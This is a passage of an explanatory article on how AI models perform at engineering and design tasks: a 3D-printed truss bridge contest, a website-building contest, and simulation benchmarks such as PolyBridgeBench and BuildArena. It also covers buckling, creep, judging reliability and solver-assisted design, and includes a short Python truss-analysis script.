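In the ideal truss, bars meet at points and the joints weigh nothing. A square bar 4.2 mm thick is too thin to hold a 5 mm pin, so a real bottom chord has to widen at every joint. Some of the bridge's other 300 g or so can usefully go into these wider sections.

The buckling load also depends on how firmly the joints hold the ends of a bar. *Investigation on Bridging Defects in 3D-Printed Polylactic Acid Beams* gives Euler's formula with a factor for the ends, which is 4 if both are fixed and 0.25 if one is free. Bars free to rotate at both ends, as in the example, have a factor of 1. A slender bar held in tight square sockets can therefore be several times as strong as the same bar on loose round pins.

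Misaligned joints weaken a bridge. If a joint pushes on the 7.7 mm bar 2 mm off its centre, the bar bends from the start and reaches 50 MPa at about 60% of the ideal load. A bar printed with a half-millimetre bow loses about 13% of its strength.

Claude's bridge had 17 parts and Muse Spark's had 49, so they needed at least 16 and 48 connections. Suppose each connection has a 1% chance of a serious fault. The chance of at least one fault is then 15% for Claude's bridge and 38% for Muse Spark's, and a simple truss can fail if one important joint does. Small parts also have an advantage, because each can be printed in its strongest orientation. Muse Spark's bridge came second, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's, despite its 49 parts.

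The spot where the load meets the bridge is a common weak point. *3D Printing Competition*, the American Society of Civil Engineers' 2026 rules for a student contest, advises teams to connect that area well to the rest of the structure so that the deck doesn't give way on its own. The New Jersey Institute of Technology reported that at a 2021 contest held there, its own team's bridge failed at 127 kg when a section of deck broke while the rest of the structure held together. When a bridge fails this way, its load shows only how strong one small area was, and the strength of the truss remains unknown.

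### Bowing sideways

A truss's top chord can bow sideways, out of the plane shown in a side-view drawing. The triangles don't prevent this, because they all lie in that plane. Only parts that run across the bridge, such as bars between two top chords, can prevent it.

Leaving out all such bracing can weaken the bridge more than any other omission in the example. The length in Euler's formula becomes the whole span instead of the 100 mm between joints, so the 7.7 mm chord buckles when the bridge carries about 3.5 lb. The real limit would be somewhat higher because the force in the chord decreases towards the supports, but still a small fraction of 130 lb.

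Flat bars have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A bar 15 mm tall and 4 mm wide has the same 60 mm² cross-section as the square bar, but it buckles in its thin direction when the load on the bridge reaches 35 lb. A truss panel is easiest to print lying down, so a designer who wants to save time may well make it thin in that direction.

### Slow sagging

Plastic under a steady load keeps stretching, which engineers call creep. *Viscoelastic Creep of 3D-Printed Polyethylene Terephthalate Glycol Samples* measured it in PETG, another common printing plastic. Samples held at less than half their breaking stress stretched up to another 1% in five hours. If the bottom chord of the example bridge stretched that much at its most heavily stressed point, the middle would sink by about 3 mm.

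Creep is more dangerous in the top chord than the sag suggests, because a slightly bowed bar bows further as the plastic gives and can buckle after several minutes under a weight that it held at first. Joints can also loosen. The force in a stretched or squeezed piece of plastic fades even if the piece doesn't move, so a pin that relies on a tight fit gradually loses some of its grip. *Stress Relaxation Behavior of Additively Manufactured Polylactic Acid (PLA)* lists this fading of force, called stress relaxation, alongside creep.

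Loading speed also affects the result. *Thermo-Mechanical Behavior and Strain Rate Sensitivity of 3D-Printed Polylactic Acid (PLA)* reports that PLA filament gave way at 55 MPa when pulled quickly and at 42 MPa when pulled a hundred times more slowly. A tester who adds weights quickly could therefore measure a higher strength for the same bridge.

Better software would not necessarily have helped the AI models predict any of this. *Mesostructure, Toolpaths and the Finite-Element Prediction Gap in the Flexural Response* reviews 26 computer models of printed plastic that researchers had checked against bending tests. None of them accounted for changes in the plastic's properties with time or temperature. In one set of tests, PLA lost 46% of its bending strength between 25 and 50 °C.

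### Printed bridges designed by people

Bridges designed by people also differ widely in strength. In ASCE's contest, teams of undergraduates print a PLA bridge with a clear span of 20 inches (508 mm), and judges load it at the centre. The best bridge at each event gets 30 points for strength, and the others get points in proportion to their load divided by weight. Scores from ASCE (2026) and its other regional events therefore show how far apart the best and worst bridges were.

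| Regional event | Teams | Points for the lowest-scoring bridge | Best compared with worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCE, Gulf Coast | 5 | 3.81 | 7.9 times |
| ASCE, Mid-America | 5 | 4.95 | 6.1 times |
| ASCE, Metropolitan | 3 | 6.47 | 4.6 times |
| ASCE, Indiana-Kentucky | 6 | 7.93 | 3.8 times |
| ASCE, Mid-Atlantic | 4 | 15.08 | 2.0 times |
| ASCE, Intermountain Southwest | 3 | 21.13 | 1.4 times |

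Penalties for breaking the rules count as extra weight, so they may slightly exaggerate some of these gaps. Even so, the factor of 7.4 between Claude's bridge and GPT-6 Astra's is within the range for engineering students, though near the top.

It is harder to say whether 130 lb is a high load, because ASCE stops its tests at 70 lb for safety. A bridge that reaches the limit can improve its score only by being lighter, and would have to weigh about 237 g to match Claude's ratio of 134. The winning bridge at the 2025 Mid-Atlantic event weighed 0.87 lb (395 g) and sagged 0.6 mm under 25 lb, according to York College of Pennsylvania's *York College ASCE Student Engineering Team Wins First Place* (2025). If it held the full 70 lb, its ratio was about 80, but it might have held much more without the limit. The college also reported that many other teams had copied existing bridges, while York's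 team designed its bridge only for a single weight in the middle. The models in Nickson's contest could have done the same.

Heavier loads are common where the rules allow them. At NJIT's contest on 20 November 2021 (*First Annual 2021 David Good 3D Printed Bridge Competition*), the three college bridges failed at 47, 87 and 127 kg, or about 104, 192 and 280 lb. NJIT didn't publish their weights, but it described the Princeton bridge, which failed at 87 kg, as much lighter than the other two. For high schools, NJIT's *David Good 3D Printing Competition* (2024) allows bridges of up to 1,000 g of PLA over a 20-inch clear span and tests them with loads of up to about 309 lb.

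The closest comparison comes from that school contest. *David Good 3D-Printed Bridge Competition 2025*, a post by Gharat on the site of the software company SelfCAD, says a bridge from Manalapan High School weighed less than 2 lb and held more than 300 lb, a ratio above 150. A load of 250 lb over 24 inches produces the same bending moment as 300 lb over the school contest's 20 inches, so the equivalent ratio would be about 125, close to Claude's 134. The school bridge may have been about twice as heavy as Claude's, though, which would help. Where buckling sets the limit, doubling every bar's cross-sectional area quadruples the load the bridge can hold and so doubles the ratio. But the students' bridge also had to include a smooth deck and an open passage 89 mm square, which add weight without necessarily adding much strength.

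By these figures, 130 lb is an ordinary load for a printed bridge of roughly this length, and a good one for 440 g of plastic. A fair comparison would need a bridge designed by people for the same span, filament limit and load position, with its weight and breaking load measured. No results for such a bridge seem to have been published. The people and the AI would also need equal chances to improve their designs. NJIT reports that many school teams now run simulations, build prototypes and revise their bridges several times before its contest.

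## The first Agent Wars episode: five models build websites

The Agent Wars series began in July 2026, about two months before the bridge contest. Nickson gave five AI models the same three briefs for marketing websites and reported the results in The Signal. According to the newsletter, the series aims "to see which model is most capable".

Building websites is a relevant test for readers of The Signal. The newsletter offers to teach them how to use new technology to make better content and build an online business, and in August 2025 it published a tutorial on making a website with AI in 15 minutes. Many of them want to know which product to use to build a site, which isn't necessarily the one with the most capable model.

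### The three briefs

One brief was for the world-tour website of a fictional band. The model had to invent the band, its look, a global schedule, a ticket system, a discography and merchandise. Another was for the launch site of an invented big-budget fantasy role-playing game, with characters, factions, a world map, a countdown and pictures of the game.

The last brief, for a coffee shop with a co-working space, left much less room for invention. Names, colours, prices, opening hours, menu items and membership details all had to match the brief exactly. If the brief priced an item at $4.50 and the site showed $4.75, that would be an error, whereas a fictional band's tour dates could be wrong only if the model contradicted itself.

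### Scoring and results

Each website could earn up to 50 points, for a maximum of 150 over three rounds. Pass-or-fail technical checks were worth up to 25 points and covered criteria including accurate content, working buttons, a layout that adapted to different screens, and a stable, fast page. Creativity was worth up to 15 points, based on criteria including the central idea, originality and depth. Taste was worth up to 10, based on composition, typography, colour and polish.

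| Model | Company | Application | Score out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | ChatGPT desktop app | 121 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Claude desktop app | 118 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | meta.ai | 100 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceX | Cursor | 99 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | Antigravity desktop app | 99 |

Creativity and taste made up 75 of the 150 points, so half the score depended on judgement. The totals don't show which half decided the contest. GPT-5.6 Sol could have passed all 75 checks and earned 46 points for creativity and taste, or passed only 46 checks and earned all 75 of those points.

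The choice of weights can also decide a close contest. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol passed six more checks than Fable 5 but earned three fewer points for creativity and taste. It would lead by three points under Nickson's rules. If the checks counted for a quarter of the score instead of half, Fable 5 would win with the same websites.

The checks are harder to dispute, but each is worth one point regardless of importance. A model could lose no more for a ticket button that does nothing than for a page that loads slightly too slowly.

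### Who judged the websites

The newsletter describes the judging as blind, but doesn't name the judges or say how many there were. Hiding the models' names prevents open favouritism, but works less well if a judge watched the sites being built or recognises a model's usual style.

Human judges often disagree about design. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) avoided scores out of ten because designers interpret such scales differently and are swayed by their reference points. They showed 194 professionals, including designers, web developers and researchers, two AI-made websites at a time and asked which one they would rather deliver to a client. Nickson could do the same with five entrants. Each judge would need ten comparisons per brief to cover every pair, or thirty in all.

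In *WebDevJudge* (2025), the best AI judge agreed with experts on only about 70% of website comparisons. Newer models with detailed instructions do somewhat better. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three AI models scored app designs made in Figma, a professional design program. The scores matched professional designers' preferences in 65.6% of comparisons when the models gave only an overall impression, and in 76.6% when they used 22 specific criteria. Nickson's lists of what counts as creativity and taste may have helped in the same way, whether the judges were people or AI models.

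### A lead of three points

GPT-5.6 Sol's three-point lead averages one point per website. It could have come from passing one extra check in each round, or from a judge giving 12 for creativity where another would have given 11.

A rough calculation shows how easily judging alone could produce such a gap. Each model received six scores that depended on judgement, one for creativity and one for taste in each round. Suppose that each score is typically off by one point and that the errors are independent. The difference between two models' totals then has a typical error of

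√(6 + 6) ≈ 3.5 points.

Two models whose websites deserved the same total would finish three or more points apart in about 39% of contests. If each score is typically off by only half a point, that falls to about 8%. Errors of either size are far too small to explain the 18-point gap between Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, but they could easily change the order of the bottom three, which finished within one point of each other.

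The calculation may overstate the contest's reliability because it assumes that errors partly cancel out, whereas a judge who likes one model's style would favour it in all three rounds. It also leaves out variation between attempts, although three different briefs give a steadier result than a single bridge does.

Even large professional panels leave some uncertainty. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, the top tool won 67.5% of its comparisons and the second won 57.1%, but the 95% ranges for their ratings still overlapped after 4,075 votes.

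Another test put the top two in the opposite order. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), which maintains a widely used toolkit for building web applications, published coding scores for 17 models, with three runs of each task. Fable 5 scored 90% and GPT-5.6 Sol 84%. Later versions of the other three entrants scored below both, though Grok 4.6 was only one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured working code, not visual appeal, so it doesn't contradict Nickson's result, but it does make GPT-5.6 Sol's three-point win weaker evidence of a general lead in web development.

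### Five models in five applications

Each model ran in a different harness. Four used desktop applications that can work with files on a computer. Muse Spark ran on Meta's website because, according to Nickson, it was the only entrant without a harness of its own. It also ran on a setting called "Thinking" instead of "High". If the website gave Muse Spark no way to open its pages in a browser and check them for faults, it had to get more right on the first try than its rivals did.

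Claude had a different handicap because Anthropic's models can't generate images or video. Nickson connected it to Higgsfield, an outside service that can. AI with Remy's *i automated my meta ads in 20 minutes* describes a related Higgsfield package that gives Claude access to more than 30 image and video models. Two of the three briefs called for a complete visual world, so images could have affected the marks for both taste and creativity. Some of Claude's 118 points may therefore be due to another company's image model. Claude could also have lost points if its rivals had better image generators or used them more smoothly.

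Huang and colleagues removed both differences from their test. All eleven models worked in Claude Code with the same four Figma tools, and each task came with its own images, logos and icons. Professional designers preferred Claude Opus 5.5's work in 78% of its comparisons and GPT-6 Astra's in 68%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only model also in Nickson's first episode, came last with 14%. Google's Antigravity application is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its low score in Agent Wars. Claude Code may still suit some models better than others, and Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the winning model.

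How much a harness matters seems to depend on the task. For programming, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of one set of problems in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons use a single run. They ran seven models in three harnesses, repeated many of the runs unchanged, and found that switching the harness changed about as many results as running the same one again. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 in every harness. The exceptions depended on the model. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

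Those tasks were mostly repairs to existing code, where a harness adds little beyond a way to read files and run tests. In design work, it can also supply templates, pictures and layout instructions. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) compared harnesses that used the same language model, and designers chose the paper's own specialised system over OpenAI's Codex in 70% of judgements. The system's developers ran that test, so the figure may overstate its advantage. Still, Jung and colleagues found similar differences among tools they had not built. Win rates among ten website builders ranged from 39% to 68%, even though several probably used the same underlying models.

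Nickson's applications were general-purpose, so their effect was probably smaller than in these design tests. A small effect would be enough, though, because three points is only 2% of the maximum score.

The first episode therefore compares products as well as models. This helps someone choosing between the ChatGPT and Claude apps, who will get the model, the harness and the image tools together. It is weaker evidence for the series' stated aim of finding the most capable model. A second round with all five models in one harness, using the same pictures, would help separate the models' abilities from the effects of their harnesses and image tools.

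### Cost and time

Nickson recorded the time and cost of each website but left them out of the score, though both could matter a good deal to a small business. In July, according to the blogger kenhuangus, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2 and $6 for Grok 4.5, and $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.1. A website's code counts as output, and Fable 5's output price was almost twelve times Muse Spark's. The cost of a finished site also depends on how many tokens each model uses, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller.

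### Compared with the bridge contest

| Company | Website entrant | Place | Bridge entrant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1st | GPT-6 Astra | 3rd |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 2nd | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 3rd | Muse Spark 1.3 | 2nd |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.5 | Joint 4th | Grok 4.7 | Could not stand |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Joint 4th | None | Did not take part |
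| Moonshot AI | None | Did not take part | Kimi K3 | Could not be assembled |

No model took part in both episodes. For the bridge contest, four companies entered newer models and Moonshot AI took Google's place. The combined results could therefore rank companies at best, and that ranking would mix two very different skills.

Measuring the load a bridge carries avoids arguments about taste, but the website scores were less sensitive to a single mistake because they gave partial credit. A site loses a point for one broken button, while a missing joint may leave a bridge unable to carry any load. The lowest website score was 82% of the winner's, and every losing bridge finished much further behind the winning one.

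The website contest is also easier to repeat, because Nickson published its prompts and scoring rules. A reader who doubts the three-point lead can give the same briefs to the same models, while those models are still available, and apply the same checks. Repeating the bridge challenge would require a 3D printer, several kilograms of filament and the prompt, which is missing.

### How close the models came to human designers

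Nickson thought the best models were still some way from "the human craft and precision of the world's best web builders", and put them at roughly 65 to 70% of the way there. This figure is a personal impression, and it can't be derived from the scores because no human-made website went through the same judging.

A Google study, *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), made a similar comparison between an AI system built on Google's Gemini models and freelance web developers, who were paid $100 to $130 per site to answer the same requests. Raters preferred the freelancer's site in 50% of comparisons and the AI's in 35%, and had no preference in the rest. On a second set of requests, the split was 55.5% to 30%. The freelancers could use AI tools, so the study partly compared AI alone with people working with AI. They were well-reviewed contractors but not the world's best,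 so the gap between the AI and the best developers is probably wider.

Originality may be a particular weakness. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures from six AI image generators with award-winning posters and other designs made for the same purposes. All six scored lower than the human work on creative originality, although one, ArtArk, scored higher overall. The evidence is limited, because a single AI model did all the scoring and the benchmark's code is published under ArtArk's name. Polish is also a problem. Of the Figma designs that Huang and colleagues examined, 70% had too much empty space and 68% had inconsistencies in their data or logic, such as a progress bar that didn't match its number.

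The models' advantage is much clearer on price and speed. The freelancers took about three to five hours per site, while Nickson describes getting a good website in a few minutes for a few dollars. After the contest, Nickson had GPT-5.6 Sol build the Agent Wars website, which took less than 30 minutes from start to publication.

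## Bridges designed by language models in simulation

Printing a bridge takes hours and up to 500 g of filament, whereas a computer game can test one in seconds. Researchers have used two such games to run far more bridge trials than anyone could print. Others have connected language models to the software engineers use to calculate forces, and a bridge contest could allow this too.

### How a level of PolyBridgeBench works

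*PolyBridgeBench* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) tested six models on 189 levels of Poly Bridge, a game in which the player builds a bridge and then watches vehicles try to cross it. For each level, the model receives a screenshot and exact data on the fixed anchor points, the permitted materials, the weight of each vehicle, the budget and any area the bridge must avoid. It replies with the coordinates of each joint, and with the material of each member and the two joints it connects. Road and wood members can be up to 2 m long and cost $200 and $180 per metre respectively. Steel members can be up to 4 m long and are more than twice as strong, but cost $450 per metre.

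For example, four road pieces can cross a flat gap 8 m wide. A simple truss above them has four joints at a height of 1.7 m, eight wooden members sloping down to the deck and three more along the top. It costs about $5,500 with wooden members and about $11,400 with steel ones.

A program then checks the design and rejects it if it has members that are too long, joints that connect to nothing, duplicate members or moved anchors, or if it costs too much. If the example's top joints were 10 cm higher, its sloping members would be too long, at 2.06 m, and the program would reject it.

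The checker doesn't estimate strength. The example would still be legal without its three top members, because every joint would still connect to an anchor. But if the joints turn freely, as in an ideal truss, the deck would be a chain of hinged pieces and would sag under the first vehicle. To find such faults, the benchmark loads every legal design into the game and runs the physics for 12 seconds. The design succeeds only if all the vehicles reach their targets in that time, so a bridge that holds but leaves a vehicle stuck or still on its way counts as a failure.

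Each model can submit up to three complete designs per level. If a design is illegal, the model receives a list of the rules it broke. If the crossing fails, the model receives four frames from the simulation.

The benchmark reports three measures:

- Validity is the share of levels on which at least one of the model's designs was legal.
- Success is the share on which at least one design got every vehicle across.
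- Recovery covers only the levels on which a legal design failed in the game while the model still had a call left. It is the share of those levels on which a later design succeeded.

### Legal designs and working bridges

The researchers ran every level with two budgets. For the strict one, they built a working bridge by hand and based the limit on it, which gave limits between $6,500 and $42,000. The loose budget was $50,000 on every level. These are the results after three calls:

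| Model | Legal, strict budget | Successful, strict budget | Legal, loose budget | Successful, loose budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.4% | 50.8% | 97.9% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.0% | 24.9% | 96.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.7% | 14.8% | 79.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.7% | 7.4% | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.1% | 6.3% | 41.8% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.4% | 1.6% | 92.1% | 12.2% |

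Qwen3-VL-Plus had the widest gap between legal designs and working ones. With the loose budget, it produced a legal bridge on more than nine levels in ten, but its bridges got the vehicles across on only about one in eight. A benchmark that checked only whether designs were legal would have placed it close to Claude and Gemini.

Claude led under the strict budget mostly because it produced legal designs on more levels, 167 compared with Gemini's 70. Gemini's legal designs worked more often, on 67% of levels against 57% for Claude's. This comparison may favour Gemini, because the levels where it produced a legal design were probably easier on average. But under the loose budget, when both models nearly always produced legal designs, Gemini was still slightly ahead, with 160 successes to Claude's 154. Each model had only one run per level, so chance could easily explain a gap of six levels.

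The task was much harder on the 40 levels that combined several difficulties, such as a heavy vehicle and a rock that the bridge had to clear. Under the strict budget, Claude succeeded on 15.0% of these levels and Gemini on 5.0%, while the other four models failed on all of them.

None of these model versions entered the printed contest. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 come from the same companies as three of its entrants, and a Claude model finished first in both tests, but one model's success is weak evidence of how a different model from the same company will perform. The tasks also differ. Poly Bridge designs are two-dimensional, so their top chords can't bow sideways, and nobody has to print or assemble them. Bridges earn no extra points for holding more than the vehicles on their level.

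### Why the designs failed

The models failed in different ways. Under the strict budget, 94.3% of Claude's recorded errors were legal designs that failed in the game. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 often broke the length limits, so those designs were never simulated. Overlong members made up 50.9% of GPT-5.2's errors and 60.0% of Kimi K2.5's under the loose budget, and were still the largest category under the strict budget.

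Gemini's errors changed with the budget. Under a tight budget, 93.5% of them were overlong members or excessive cost, and 4.2% were failures in the game. The benchmark doesn't simulate illegal designs, so the 4.2% excludes any that would also have collapsed.

A model can find an overlong member by calculating the distance between its two joints, and a few lines of code can check the whole design this way. To work out whether a legal bridge will hold, the model needs to know the forces in every member, which the benchmark doesn't calculate.

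### Repairing a bridge after it fails

Claude had the best recovery rate under the strict budget, at 22.0%. On 91 levels, one of its legal designs failed while it still had a call left, and it went on to solve 20 of them. Under the loose budget, it solved 31 of 62 such levels, or 50%. Part of the difference may be that the simplest repair is to use stronger material, which the strict budget often rules out.

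Zhao and colleagues describe in detail two of Claude's attempts to bridge a 14 m gap above a rock. In one, two vehicles had to cross, and the first bridge, which had 37 members, broke near its right side. Claude kept the shape and changed six wooden members to steel, but the bridge failed again in much the same way. Claude then changed the remaining fifteen wooden members to steel, and both vehicles got across.

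The other level had a single vehicle that weighed as much as three of those in the first level. Claude's first design already used steel everywhere except the road, and it collapsed after about three seconds. The second design was deeper and had 45 members. It stayed up, but the vehicle got stuck near the start. Claude attributed this to the road being too steep there, so its third design was a gentler arch with 37 members. This bridge collapsed.

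Four pictures of a failed crossing may show where the bridge broke but not how close each member was to its limit, so a model can't easily tell whether to strengthen six members or all twenty-one. As far as the published account shows, Nickson's contest didn't let the models revise their designs after a load test.

### BuildArena and 64 attempts at the same bridge

*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first posted in October 2025, used another game, Besiege, in which players build machines from blocks. The models had to build bridges, rockets and load-carrying vehicles. Since Besiege has no text interface, the researchers wrote a program that accepts commands such as one to attach a block to a certain face, reports the new shape in words and rejects blocks that overlap.

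The bridge task, called Support, is closer to Nickson's challenge than Poly Bridge is. The bridge rests on both sides of a gap with nothing holding it down, and a load sits at its centre. The load grows steadily from zero until it sinks below the gap. The bridge's score is the highest weight it supported. The gap is 5, 10 or 20 units wide, and a small wooden block is one unit wide.

Each model attempted each task 64 times, which shows how much one model's bridges can vary. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't reflect what current models can do. The table lists the two models with the highest success rates on the two narrower gaps.

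| Model | Gap | Successful bridges out of 64 | Mean load, all attempts | Mean load, successful bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 units | 55 | 324.9 | About 378 |
| GPT-5 | 10 units | 38 | 178.4 | About 300 |
| GPT-5 | 20 units | 7 | 24.9 | About 228 |
| Grok 4 | 5 units | 30 | 211.4 | About 451 |
| Grok 4 | 10 units | 10 | 44.5 | About 285 |
| Grok 4 | 20 units | 0 | 0 | None |

The last column is based on the assumption that a failed bridge counted as zero. This seems right, because every model with no successes on a bridge task also had a mean load of zero.

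On the 10-unit gap, GPT-5 was clearly better than Grok 4, yet 26 of its 64 bridges failed. If a contest had used one random attempt from each model, only GPT-5's bridge would have worked about 50% of the time, and only Grok 4's about 6% of the time. Both bridges would have failed 34% of the time, and the result would not have shown which model was better.

On the narrowest gap, GPT-5's bridges worked far more often than Grok 4's, but Grok 4's successful bridges held about 19% more load on average. Grok 4 could therefore easily have won a contest in which both bridges stood.

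Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of each word, doesn't necessarily make its bridges consistent. On the narrowest gap, ByteDance's Seed 1.6 succeeded in 45.3% of attempts at the usual temperature and 43.8% at a temperature of zero. Results at zero still varied between attempts with identical instructions.

### Prompts, workflows and second chances

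The instructions also had a large effect. When Xia and colleagues gave GPT-5 an example of a strong bridge for the narrowest gap, its success rate fell from 85.9% to 65.6%. GPT-4o's fell from 40.6% to 25.0%. The researchers attribute this to the models trying to copy the example instead of working out their own designs. These results suggest checking whether a picture of a good truss helps entrants before including one in a bridge contest.

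BuildArena's standard harness assigns five roles to copies of the same model, including a planner, a reviewer and a builder that places the blocks. On the narrowest gap, Seed 1.6 succeeded in 45.3% of attempts with all five roles, 22.6% with a builder working alone, and 4.7% with a builder and one adviser. Changing the harness can therefore matter more than changing the model, although the five roles gave no consistent advantage on harder tasks.

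The researchers also gave Seed 1.6 the simulation results for 18 of its failed bridges and let it revise them. Thirteen worked after one revision, and all 18 did after four. The result after four revisions is weak evidence that feedback helped, because four fresh attempts without feedback would have produced at least one working bridge about 91% of the time. The result after one revision is stronger evidence. One fresh attempt at each of the 18 bridges would have produced about eight working bridges on average, and thirteen or more only about 2% of the time. Feedback therefore seems to have helped, at least on this easy task.

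### Agents that run structural analysis

Engineers rarely wait for a bridge to collapse before they look for its weak members. They describe the structure to a program called a solver, which calculates the forces. The usual method treats each member as a spring of known stiffness and looks for the joint movements at which all the forces balance. For a simple structure, this means solving

K u = F,

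where F lists the loads, u lists the unknown movements and K contains the stiffness of the members and how they connect. The movements then give the force in each member.

*Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can prepare this calculation. It extends earlier research on flat frames, including *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025), which used twenty test problems.

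The agents start from a written description of a building frame. One agent extracts the dimensions, materials and loads, and another divides the building into floors. Others then list the joints, beams, floor slabs and columns, and add the supports and loads. The last two turn these lists into a script for SAP2000, a commercial solver. Between steps, the system checks for faults such as duplicate joints and beams with no end point. SAP2000 then calculates the frame's deformation and the axial forces, shear forces and bending moments in its members.

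The system was right in 90% of 100 trials, ten on each of ten frames. A trial counted as right only if every result the researchers compared was within 1% of the result from their own model. An average run took about three minutes and cost $0.19.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to write the whole script in one go, got none of the frames right. Much of the trouble came from SAP2000's unusual file format. The program could open only 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47% of Gemini's, and many of those had missing beams or other faults. The successful system used smaller open-weight models, so dividing the work into small, checked steps probably mattered more than the models' general ability. *Human-Enhanced Loop Modeling (HELM)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for concrete bridge barriers. An agent that worked in checked steps built the geometry correctly in 40% of cases, or 80% with retries,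 while two models that worked in one go never did.

The remaining errors would be risky in a bridge design. In some failed trials, the agents left out a load or gave a column the properties of a beam. The solver can still produce results that look normal from such a model, and if a load is missing, every member may look safer than it is. The system also handles only rectangular-grid frames without diagonal bracing, so it would need changes before it could analyse a truss, which depends on its diagonals.

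### What a solver could change in a bridge contest

An agent doesn't need commercial software to analyse a simple truss. This Python script does it for a truss 600 mm long and 100 mm deep, with square PLA bars and a load of 578 N (130 lb) at the middle:

```python
import numpy as np

load, E, side = 578, 3000, 8                  # N, N/mm2, mm
joints = np.array([(x, 0) for x in range(0, 601, 100)] +
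                  [(x, 100) for x in range(100, 501, 100)], float)
bars = ([(i, i + 1) for i in range(6)] +      # bottom chord
        [(i, i + 1) for i in range(7, 11)] +  # top chord
        [(i, i + 6) for i in range(1, 6)] +   # uprights
        [(0, 7), (7, 2), (8, 3), (3, 10), (4, 11), (11, 6)])

A = np.zeros((2 * len(joints), len(bars) + 3))
length = np.zeros(len(bars))
for k, (i, j) in enumerate(bars):
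    d = joints[j] - joints[i]
    length[k] = np.hypot(*d)
    A[2*i:2*i+2, k] = d / length[k]
    A[2*j:2*j+2, k] = -d / length[k]
A[0, -3] = A[1, -2] = A[13, -1] = 1           # supports

p = np.zeros(2 * len(joints))
p[7] = -load                                  # middle of the bottom chord
force = np.linalg.solve(A, -p)[:len(bars)]    # positive means tension

limit = np.pi**2 * E * side**4 / 12 / length**2
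print(load / max(-force / limit))             # load at first buckling, in N
```

This truss has just enough bars to be rigid, so the script can find the forces by balancing each joint, without using stiffness. It then compares the compression in each bar with Euler's buckling limit. With bars 8 mm thick, the first one buckles at about 674 N (151 lb). With 5 mm bars, this happens at about 103 N (23 lb). If the designer leaves out a diagonal, the equations no longer have a unique solution and the script stops with an error. An agent could use these checks to catch a missing bar or a thin chord before anyone prints the bridge.

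The best models can do much of this without a solver. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about flat trusses, and the models scored between 64.5% and 97.0%. But designing a bridge involves many such calculations. If each has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a model gets twenty in a row right only about 54% of the time. A script makes no arithmetic slips, so a model that uses one can compare dozens of layouts and bar sizes.

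Solver results are also more useful than pictures of a collapse for repairing a design. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, tested solver feedback on 44 beams, trusses and frames. After each analysis, their system gave the language model a list of every limit the design broke, the size of each violation, and the direction in which to change the design. The share of designs that met the building code rose from 56.8% to 98.6%, while the average amount of material fell by about 5.8%. Adding more agents without this feedback made no difference.

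For trusses, the share rose from 0% to 100%. The 0% reflects the test's setup, since all six truss cases began with bars that were too small. These cases are still relevant because one thin bar could explain GPT-6 Astra's low load in the printed contest. The system could change only the sizes and materials of the members, and all of its remaining failures were frames whose layout was wrong from the start.

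A model with more freedom can also change a design's proportions. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a stent, a small metal scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. They allowed it 15 simulations, including one of the original design. It reduced the strain in the most heavily strained bends by 32%. Three quarters of the improvement came from the first three designs, which it proposed after seeing only the results for the original.

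To check whether the model used the simulation results, the researchers reran two stages with the results shuffled between bends. In the reruns after the first round, the model predicted the highest strain where the shuffled figures put it. In those that started just before its best design, its changes no longer targeted the bends that were really under the most strain. The researchers did only two reruns of each kind at each stage, but these suggest that the model's detailed corrections depended on the simulation results, while its first idea came from general knowledge.

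The same researchers tested several models three times each on the simpler problem of reducing the highest stress around a hole in a plate. GPT-6 Astra reduced it by 40 to 45%, Claude Fable 5.2 by 46 to 47% and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 33 to 40%. These ranges are narrow compared with BuildArena's mix of successes and failures. A plate is much easier to keep in one piece than a bridge made of blocks, so the solver is not the only reason for the consistency. If solver access did make bridges this consistent, though, a contest would need far fewer bridges to rank the models.

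It might also shrink the differences between models. When Luo and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every design still met the code, although they tested only five cases. The plate results suggest that some differences would remain.

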